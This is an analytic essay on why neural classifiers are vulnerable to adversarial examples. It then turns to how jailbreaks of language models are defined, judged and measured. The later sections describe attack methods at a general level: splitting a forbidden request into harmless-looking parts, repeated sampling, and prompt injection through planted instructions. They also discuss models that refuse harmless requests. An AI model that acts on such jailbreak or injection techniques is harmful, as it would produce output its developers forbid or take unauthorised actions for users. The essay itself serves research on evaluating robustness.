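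Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause, a decision boundary that is tilted so that it lies close to the data. In Petersen and Zech's example, where natural inputs have the form (t, 0), the fragile classifier's boundary is a line at only about 6 degrees to the line of natural inputs. A second classifier predicts the true label from the sign of t, and its boundary is perpendicular to the data. Both classifiers are accurate on natural inputs. If t is spread evenly between −1 and 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 can change the first classifier's answer on every input, but can change the second classifier's answer on only 10% of inputs.

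Both classifiers are linear and have only two inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension explains the difference. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) points out that one can draw the effect in a single plane for any linear classifier with two labels, however many inputs it has.

Tilting a linear classifier's boundary does not reduce its accuracy on natural inputs if they hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, discourages tilting. Tanay and Griffin found that with very strong regularisation, a linear classifier approaches one that assigns each input to the class with the nearest average, and adversarial examples are at their weakest. With very little regularisation, the boundary tilts to fit the training data and strong adversarial examples appear. Varying regularisation changes the tilt while the classifier stays linear, so this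 result is better evidence that tilting causes adversarial examples than the success of a linear attack is that linearity does.

Nor does the decision boundary have to tilt towards directions of low variance. In the unshifted version of the example with 3,072 inputs, the data vary equally in every direction, yet an attacker can flip almost every answer. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* notes that Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers. For deep networks, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. Its evidence is that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the data manifold, especially after training against a stronger attack. Other effects of adversarial training could produce the same pattern.

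Linearity is not necessary under the corrupted-instance definition, because Shafahi and colleagues' bound on the sphere applies to every classifier, however curved its boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundaries of real networks around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, then measured how sharply it curved. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant, whereas we would expect more robust networks to be less linear if linearity were the main cause.

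This evidence counts against linearity but is not conclusive, because Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is about the network's score, and a boundary can be flat even if the score changes nonlinearly on the way to it. Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary stays close throughout large, continuous regions around an image. This supports another of Goodfellow and colleagues' ideas and contradicts an early suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated points.

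Goodfellow and colleagues reported that radial basis function networks, a less linear design whose units respond only near particular points, were less vulnerable to adversarial examples. Averaging several ordinary networks reduced vulnerability only a little. But changing the design affects much more than linearity, including how the network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

### Redundant features

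In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) offer what they call a proof that feature redundancy is necessary for adversarial examples. They split a classifier into a feature extractor T and a rule that turns the features into a label. The features are sufficient, in the statistical sense, if they keep all the input's information about the true label. The entropy H(T) measures the total information in the features. Redundancy is the amount by which H(T) exceeds the lowest entropy of any sufficient set of features.

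Their theorem uses the prediction-change definition of adversarial examples. It states that if the features are sufficient and the classifier has adversarial examples, the features must be redundant. The proof builds a new extractor that gives each adversarial input the features of some ordinary input. Merging feature values this way lowers the entropy, so the original features supposedly contained more information than necessary.

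The proof also requires the new features to be sufficient, and nothing guarantees this. Suppose the only possible inputs are 0.49, with label 0, and 0.51, with label 1, and both are equally common. The classifier uses the input itself as its feature and is always right. The feature has no redundancy, because it contains one bit of information and identifying the label takes one bit. At a radius of 0.02, the two inputs are still adversarial examples of each other under the prediction-change definition. Giving them the same feature would reduce the entropy to zero but also erase all information about the label.

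One could repair this by requiring the true label to stay the same, but inputs with zero probability would still not affect the theorem's measure of redundancy. Suppose the tilted classifier's only natural inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Its feature is the sign of its score, a single bit that identifies the label. The input (1, −0.11) fools the classifier without changing the true label, but it never occurs naturally, so it adds nothing to the entropy and the redundancy is still zero. If one counts attacked inputs as data, the feature no longer identifies the true label, and the theorem does not apply.

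The theorem therefore holds only if the adversarial inputs have positive probability and merging their features loses no information about the label. These are severe restrictions, because attackers usually supply inputs that would not otherwise occur.

Redundancy is not sufficient for adversarial examples, because a redundant input or feature is harmless if the network does not use it. Wang and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and their toy network illustrates the point. It should report whether two bits are equal, but it also receives an irrelevant third bit through two connections, each with a weight of −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine possible settings of these weights, the one with both at 0 makes no errors. Each of the other eight gets four or six of the eight possible inputs wrong.

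Their experiments on image networks show only correlations. As they increased the share of adversarial examples in training, accuracy under attack rose and the estimated entropy of the last layer's features fell. Adversarial training could have caused both changes. They also expected adversarial images to be more complex than ordinary ones, but the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for very small perturbations, barely increased the average compressed size of CIFAR-10 images, from 741.4 to 741.6 bytes.

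### Patterns learned from data

Another proposal is that networks are vulnerable because they learn predictive but fragile patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. A network with random weights has learned nothing from data, so checking it for adversarial examples directly tests whether learned patterns are necessary.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, that assign one of two labels by the sign of a score. They prove that for any fixed input whose values lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the sign with probability at least 95% over the choice of weights. If most of the input's n values are not close to 0, the step's length as a fraction of the input's length shrinks in proportion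 to 1/√n. For 3,072 values, this fraction is 1.8% times a constant that depends on the network's design.

The main idea of the proof is simple. With high probability, all of the following are true:

- The score at x is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient of the score at x has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

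The gradient's length therefore stays at or above 2C/3 as an attacker follows it downhill from a positive score. After a distance of 2a/C, the score has fallen by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign has flipped. Showing that one straight step is enough takes more work.

The third fact means the network is nearly linear over the distance that matters, so linearity does explain the vulnerability of these random networks. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function. The last assumption rules out ordinary ReLUs. Earlier theorems covered fully connected random networks, including ones with ReLUs.

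All of these results use the prediction-change definition. With only two labels, the conclusion also holds under the corrupted-instance definition, because the network outputs both labels within the allowed distance of x, and one of them must differ from x's true label. Learned patterns are therefore not necessary for a network to be vulnerable.

But the proposal is about networks that classify well, and an untrained network does no better than guessing. Daniely and Mehalel do not show that the sensitivity of random weights survives training. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares is better evidence about networks that classify well, because the trained network was accurate and vulnerable even though no faint pattern in the data predicted the label.

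Learning a fragile pattern is not sufficient either, because the network may give it too little weight. In the two-pixel task, a classifier that adds the bold and faint pixels gives a cat a score of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2. That is enough to reverse the sign of the faint pixel, but it lowers the total only to 0.7, so the classifier still answers "cat". The retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are still good evidence that fragile patterns contribute to the vulnerability of ordinary image networks.

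### Superposition

In a common model of neural networks, each feature is a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with d outputs has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Under superposition, the network stores more than d features in directions that overlap, yet a later layer can still recover their values approximately. If aⱼ is the value of feature j and vⱼ is its direction, with length 1, reading along that direction gives

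aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is called interference. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make many small contributions add up. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task with a known ground truth. The inputs are divided into k groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. A linear network compresses the inputs to m numbers, with m smaller than k, then computes a score for each class. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true class.

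The most damaging perturbation can be derived from the overlaps between the class directions, and PGD found nearly the same perturbations. The cosine similarity between the derived and PGD perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The overlaps also explained how often attacks on one network worked on another. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent and each network arranged its classes differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

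Setting m equal to k removed superposition. The networks then learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This result depends on how adversarial examples are defined. A network that computes the class totals exactly is always right, so it has no adversarial examples if the definition requires the true label to stay the same. But a tiny change can still switch the label of an input close to a tie, which counts as a successful attack under the prediction-change definition.

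Widening the layer also gives the network more capacity, so Stevinson and colleagues kept the width m fixed and increased the number of classes. Accuracy under attack fell steadily, but adding classes also makes the task harder. In another experiment, they forced one class direction to be perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. This experiment separates overlap from width most cleanly, but it shows which inputs an attack uses, not how much robustness the network gains.

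Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Their experiments establish the weaker sense of the word, but a small example refutes the strict sense. Put three class directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by −0.5. The reading for class 1 is then

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃ = 1.5a₁ − 0.5(a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

The last term is the same for all three classes, so the largest reading always belongs to the class with the largest value. If no value is negative and at least one is 0, the readings also determine all three values exactly. No perturbation can make the network wrong, even though it has more features than dimensions and the features interfere.

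Superposition is not necessary either. The tilted classifier remains vulnerable even when it stores its two inputs in perpendicular directions, with no compression. Stevinson and colleagues accept that other mechanisms exist and that superposition may be secondary in networks with plenty of capacity.

For photographs, they inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers. They used the class directions to predict how an attack on one class would affect the scores of the others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one per class. This correlation measures how well they predicted the pattern of an attack's effects, not how easily the attack succeeds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, note that accuracy under attack was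 low and roughly the same across these widths. Giving the inserted layer enough dimensions for all ten classes therefore did not make the networks robust, although earlier layers may still have had superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested toy networks that store 100 features in 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The networks assign no labels, so the researchers measured vulnerability as the reconstruction error that an attack causes. They increased superposition by making features active less often, and vulnerability generally rose, though it dipped when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but the resulting networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

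In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could change robustness through adversarial training, but they could not directly change superposition. They estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. The autoencoder made smaller errors on more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. Even if that interpretation is right, the experiment shows that adversarial training affects superposition, not that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust.

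Shi and colleagues also doubt the measurement, because nobody has tested whether something other than superposition lowers the autoencoder's error. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread among an autoencoder's units, and found that this estimate can rise as networks become more robust. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that we don't yet know how common this mechanism is in deep networks or whether those networks can be vulnerable without it.

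### High-dimensional perceptual manifolds

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric cause of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of inputs it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and argue that this manifold extends in so many directions that every image, including one of a dog, is close to it.

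To sample the set, they start from random pixels and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then measure the variance λ of the samples along each of a set of perpendicular directions and compute the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

This measure of dimension is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all the directions of a CIFAR-10 image. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy. It was about 10 for natural images of one class, and another measure gave about 20. The gap was even larger on ImageNet, where the dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for natural images.

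They support the link to vulnerability with a simplified model, in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The average squared ℓ2 distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10 images, D is 3,072. The squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of low dimension to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions and roughly the volume of the network's manifold.

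High dimension brings the ellipsoid closer only if the ellipsoid is also large. A tiny ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 512, the same as the average between two random points. Even a squared distance of 50 is far more than an attacker can cover, because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a squared ℓ2 size of at most about 3. The model therefore does not predict the attacks that succeed at that radius.

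Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 networks of varying robustness and found both correlations they had predicted: more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images were further from those manifolds. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and random samples from a few of their classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. The results on ImageNet were similar.

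They infer that networks cannot become robust unless their manifolds have far fewer dimensions. In other words, they claim that low dimension is necessary for robustness, or equivalently, that high dimension is sufficient for vulnerability. The correlations support this claim because the predictions could have failed and because nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension. But the networks differ in how they were trained to resist attacks, which could affect both dimension and robustness. A better test would lower the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robustness improves.

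The method of measuring dimension may also account for part of the correlation. Random pixels vary equally in every direction, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how easily following the gradient changes the network's output, which is itself a form of vulnerability. The 90% confidence cut-off is another problem, because robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence on test photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 90%.

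The comparison with people is uneven too. People still recognise a cat after faint noise has changed every pixel, so the set of images they would confidently call a cat also extends in all 3,072 directions, and natural photographs are only a small part of that set.

The proposal does not hold for all classifiers. High dimension is not sufficient for vulnerability, because a linear classifier that separates Nakkiran's white and black squares by their total brightness can be confident on almost half of all possible images, yet it withstands ℓ∞ changes of almost 0.9. Nor is it necessary. Dividing a vulnerable network's scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities leaves every label and every adversarial example unchanged, but no input then reaches 90% confidence, so the perceptual manifolds are empty.

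Researchers do not yet know whether robust classifiers of photographs need low-dimensional manifolds. One of the 18 networks has manifolds with 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions and still classifies 43% of images correctly under attack, so very high dimension does not rule out partial robustness.

### Verdicts on the five proposals

The table applies to classifiers in general and uses "necessary" and "sufficient" in their strict senses. The last column gives the best evidence that each cause contributes to vulnerability in at least some networks.

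| Proposed cause | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Best evidence that it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity in high dimension | No: on some data, every classifier is vulnerable, however nonlinear | No: linear classifiers are robust if the classes are far enough apart | Proof for random networks, which are nearly linear over the distance an attack needs |
| Redundant features | No: a one-bit feature with no redundancy can be fragile | No: the classifier can ignore them | Correlation: feature entropy falls as adversarial training increases |
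| Fragile patterns learned from data | No: random networks are vulnerable, and so is the trained squares network | No: the classifier can give them too little weight | Experiment: networks learn to classify real images from perturbations with the wrong labels |
| Superposition | No: the tilted classifier stores two features in two dimensions | No: three classes in a plane can be error-free | Experiment on toy networks; for photographs, mainly correlations |
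| High-dimensional perceptual manifolds | No: rescaling a vulnerable network's confidence empties them | No: the total-brightness classifier is robust | Correlation across 18 networks, partly due to how the dimension is measured |

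## Applying the definitions and tests to language models

The five verdicts apply to classifiers, but a large language model writes free text, and most requests have many acceptable answers. So there is no ground truth c that assigns each prompt a single correct output, and a changed answer may be as good as the first.

Much of the research on attacking language models is therefore about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the shift from images to language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

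### A policy takes the place of the ground truth

A jailbreak succeeds if the model's response breaks a policy on acceptable output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with two functions. Let P be the plain request for forbidden content and R the model's response to the attacker's version of it. The success criterion s(R; P) is 1 if R violates the policy with respect to P, and 0 otherwise. This criterion assumes that the policy is applied perfectly, and researchers can rarely evaluate it directly. They instead use a judge J(R; P), which may be a person, a list of phrases to search for or another language model.

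The judge stands in for s, much as an image dataset's labels stand in for c. The definition also resembles the corrupted-instance definition, because the response is graded against the original request rather than the attacker's rewritten one.

Policies differ, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) say in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that no definition of harm is valid for every community. They take the developer's own rules as the standard and recommend testing models only on content that most or all developers forbid. Not every test set is limited to such content. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had presented as violations of OpenAI's policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were clearly allowed. The test counts an answer to either of those two as a successful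 attack, even though the model has made no mistake by answering.

Researchers also disagree about how much a response must contain to count as a successful jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) find no standard definition and list three thresholds in use: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt to answer, or its answer fulfils the harmful purpose. Their benchmark scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives information that would materially help someone carry it out. In most categories, a score of 2 on either scale counts as a violation.

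*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower criterion, under which a jailbreak succeeds if and only if the response contains explicit malicious content that would be of real help in causing harm. A response that praises a crime but gives no useful information is a violation on the MLCommons scales but a failed attack under this criterion.

### Why the radius loses its purpose

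The radius for images is meant to preserve the correct label. Rando and colleagues point out that a jailbreak has no such label to preserve. A model should never give out instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may use any input, however far it is from an original prompt.

A rule that certain outputs are always wrong is only an approximation, even for very dangerous content, because the input still matters in some cases. Rando and colleagues mention an attacker who puts harmful text into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no meaningful weakness. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into questions that are harmless one at a time, so no single response breaks the policy.

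Without a radius, researchers also lose their standard measure of how hard an attack is. Beyer and colleagues report that nobody has agreed on a replacement, and that researchers usually rank models by how well they withstand a collection of known attacks. One obvious candidate is the number of attempts. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

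1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other had only one. The reported success rates of 89% and 31% therefore do not show which method is better.

They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, 50 attempts at each of 160 unaltered requests. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though that study used a different judge. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, just as robust accuracy is hard to interpret without a radius.

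### How the judge changes the success rate

The simplest judge looks for standard refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The warning contained none of the listed phrases, so the judge wrongly counted it as a successful attack.

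They compared phrase matching with three ways of using a language model as the judge, and tried each way with three small models. The table gives the success rates for one attack on Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Judge: Qwen 3.5 9B | Judge: Ministral 3 8B | Judge: Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 6% | 10% | 88% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| Reconstruction game | 48% | 36% | 42% |

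Phrase matching gave 78%. The StrongREJECT rubric measures whether the response refuses, and how specific and convincing it is. In the reconstruction game, which Davis and colleagues propose, a model infers the request from the response alone. The judge then compares the inferred request with each of five similar decoys in turn, and the attack counts as successful if the inferred request is chosen as the match for the original in most comparisons.

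Each judge model also guided the attack, so every column in the table comes from a separate run, and the variation is not all due to the judge. Larger judges might also agree more closely.

Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges evaluate the same set of more than five million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. Attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. Because the gap varied from model to model, the choice of judge can determine which model looks safer.

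They also re-examined a published comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. By their reading of the chart, an automated judge rated o1 safe on 87.5% of the requests and Claude on 78.9%. If the models were equally safe, a difference that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human graders rated o1 safe on 92% and Claude on 90%, a difference that would arise by chance about 38% of the time.

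Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let q be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

tq + f(1 − q)

A comparison between two models can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose q is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If t is 90% and f is 30% for the first model, its measured rate is 60%. If t is 76% and f is 16% for the second, its measured rate is 46%.

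The formula can't correct the MLCommons benchmark's result using the error rates that Maple and colleagues measured for its judge. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, even a set of perfectly safe responses would have a measured violation rate of about 38%, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the set that Maple and colleagues used to check it.

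### Two properties that people call robustness

Beyer and colleagues use "robustness" to mean how hard it is to make a model break its developer's rules. They note that the word often refers instead to how stable a model's output is under limited changes to its input. A model can have either property without the other. For example, a model that gives the same forbidden answer to every rewording of a request has stable output but breaks the rules each time. Its output would be less stable if it refused each version in different words, but it would be following the rules.

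*Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, groups tests of both properties under "adversarial robustness". One test adds typos and paraphrases to language questions, another is designed to draw out harmful content, and a third alters ImageNet photographs within a radius of 8/255. A model that does well on one may do badly on the others. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) presents a defence against harmful output and acknowledges that it would not protect a model used as an image classifier, because no class label is harmful in itself.

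Resisting attacks is also different from refusing plain requests. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 plain requests and on versions altered by eleven attacks. The overall violation rate rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. For violent crimes it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, but for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%, and three models had lower violation rates under attack.

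The benchmark's attack rate is averaged over altered requests only, so unlike corrupted-instance risk, it can fall below the rate for plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether the three models had recognised the attacks, the models had failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge had failed to decode the answers.

A model that refuses every request passes every jailbreak test, just as the classifier that always answers "3" is always stable, so resistance to jailbreaks means little by itself. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to also report how often a model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to pop a balloon.

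### Text classification keeps the older definitions

The older definitions fit best when a model sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, because every text then has a true label. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) examines how researchers adapted the radius to this task. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a common test requires the answer to stay the same when those numbers change by at most ε.

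Almost none of the points within that radius correspond to a word, so a classifier can fail the test at a point that no text could produce. Restricting the test to real words fixes this, but the radius is again both too small and too large. Swapping words for similar ones will not turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller", although the two mean much the same. The test may also permit changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the label, because the two words occur in similar sentences and so often have similar embeddings.

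Counting changed words does not solve this. "The movie was good" and "the movie was bad" differ by one word, so if an attacker may change one word, no classifier can be robust on both under the corrupted-instance definition. As with images, a classifier could be robust on both only if the distance between them were more than twice the attacker's limit.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose replacing the radius with a linguistic rule that generates new texts from an old one, for example by swapping in synonyms or negating the sentence. A classifier is semantically robust to a rule if its average accuracy on the generated texts is at most a small amount τ below its ordinary accuracy. As in the error-region definition, accuracy is measured against the true label of each new text. Negating "the movie was good" reverses the true label, so a correct classifier has to change its answer. Because the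 definition uses an average, a classifier can satisfy it and still fail on the text an attacker would choose. A definition for security would have to require a correct answer on every generated text.

In one set of experiments, small networks classified about 90% of ordinary film reviews correctly but only 40% to 48% of simple negated sentences, where guessing would give 50%. Training two of the designs to resist changes to the embeddings left one near 40% on the negated sentences and brought the other to at most 50%, which shows that a classifier can become more stable without getting better at handling meaning. These networks had about 40,000 parameters, so their scores don't indicate how well current language models would do.

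### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues think another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress. Someone attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient of a clearly defined loss. Text can't change gradually, and no formula captures "harmful", so automated searches for attacks on language models are weak. Citing work from 2024, they write that people still find stronger jailbreaks by hand than these searches do. Defenders therefore can't reliably search for the worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

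They accept that newer models may be harder to jailbreak on average, but argue that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Their title is therefore stronger than their argument. If evaluations are as unreliable as they believe, those evaluations can't show a lack of progress either. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, the average gap between violation rates with and without attacks was 19.8 percentage points in the 2025 version and 7.57 in the 2026 version. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this as an improvement, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

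Beyer and colleagues make similar complaints but counter them by pointing out that image generation advanced rapidly even though its standard measures were biased and disagreed with human perception. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an image generator that improves on average is more useful, but a language model that improves on average can still be broken by a determined attacker, who needs only one failure.

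Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they study real security or aim at scientific understanding. For real security, demonstrating an attack can be valuable even if nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower, formal problems, such as one where the attacker can change only a limited part of a sentence.

This seems right, but even when the input is limited, someone still has to decide whether the output is harmful. A good narrow task also needs an outcome that a program can check. Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, can provide one. Researchers can check directly whether the agent then did something unauthorised, such as sending an email.

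Solving a narrow task would not show that a deployed model is safe. For example, the MNIST network that resisted small changes failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker redraw the background.

### Which conditions can still be stated

Exact conditions are still possible in text classification. If every word in a ten-word review has two permitted synonyms, the review has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and a program can check them all. A 25-word review has about 850 billion, too many to check one by one, so it requires bounds like those that verifiers compute for image networks.

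The strictest condition for resisting jailbreaks is that no input ever leads to forbidden output. Many language models fail it simply because they pick each word at random and never give any word a probability of exactly zero, so any prompt can lead to any text. A useful claim therefore has to be about how probable forbidden output is. Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model, which specifies the success criterion, the distribution of harmful requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. They also show that two success rates can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid.

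Once all this is fixed, ordinary statistics can bound the attack success rate. If 300 independent attacks from one distribution all fail, the true success rate for that distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence. The bound does not apply to an attacker who adapts to the model.

Davis and colleagues prove bounds on the true success rate when its measurement is imperfect. Let r be the share of responses from which a model can correctly infer the request. If at most a share a of the responses that fulfil a request hide what it was, and at most a share b of the others reveal it, then the true success rate lies between (r − b)/(1 − b) and r/(1 − a). In their tests, a was about 40% for substantive answers and b was at most about 1% for refusals. With those values and r = 40%, the true rate would be between 39% and 67%.

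Whether a jailbreak succeeds can also depend on the model's abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "inability" safety case, which argues that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. If a successful jailbreak has to yield useful information that the attacker did not supply, the model must be able to produce that information, but this ability is not necessary if any response without a refusal counts as a success.

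The claim that every useful language model must have jailbreaks is much harder to state precisely. The theorems about images rely on a distance between inputs and a correct label for each input, and jailbreaks have neither. The claim also needs a formal minimum level of usefulness, much as claims about all classifiers need a minimum accuracy.
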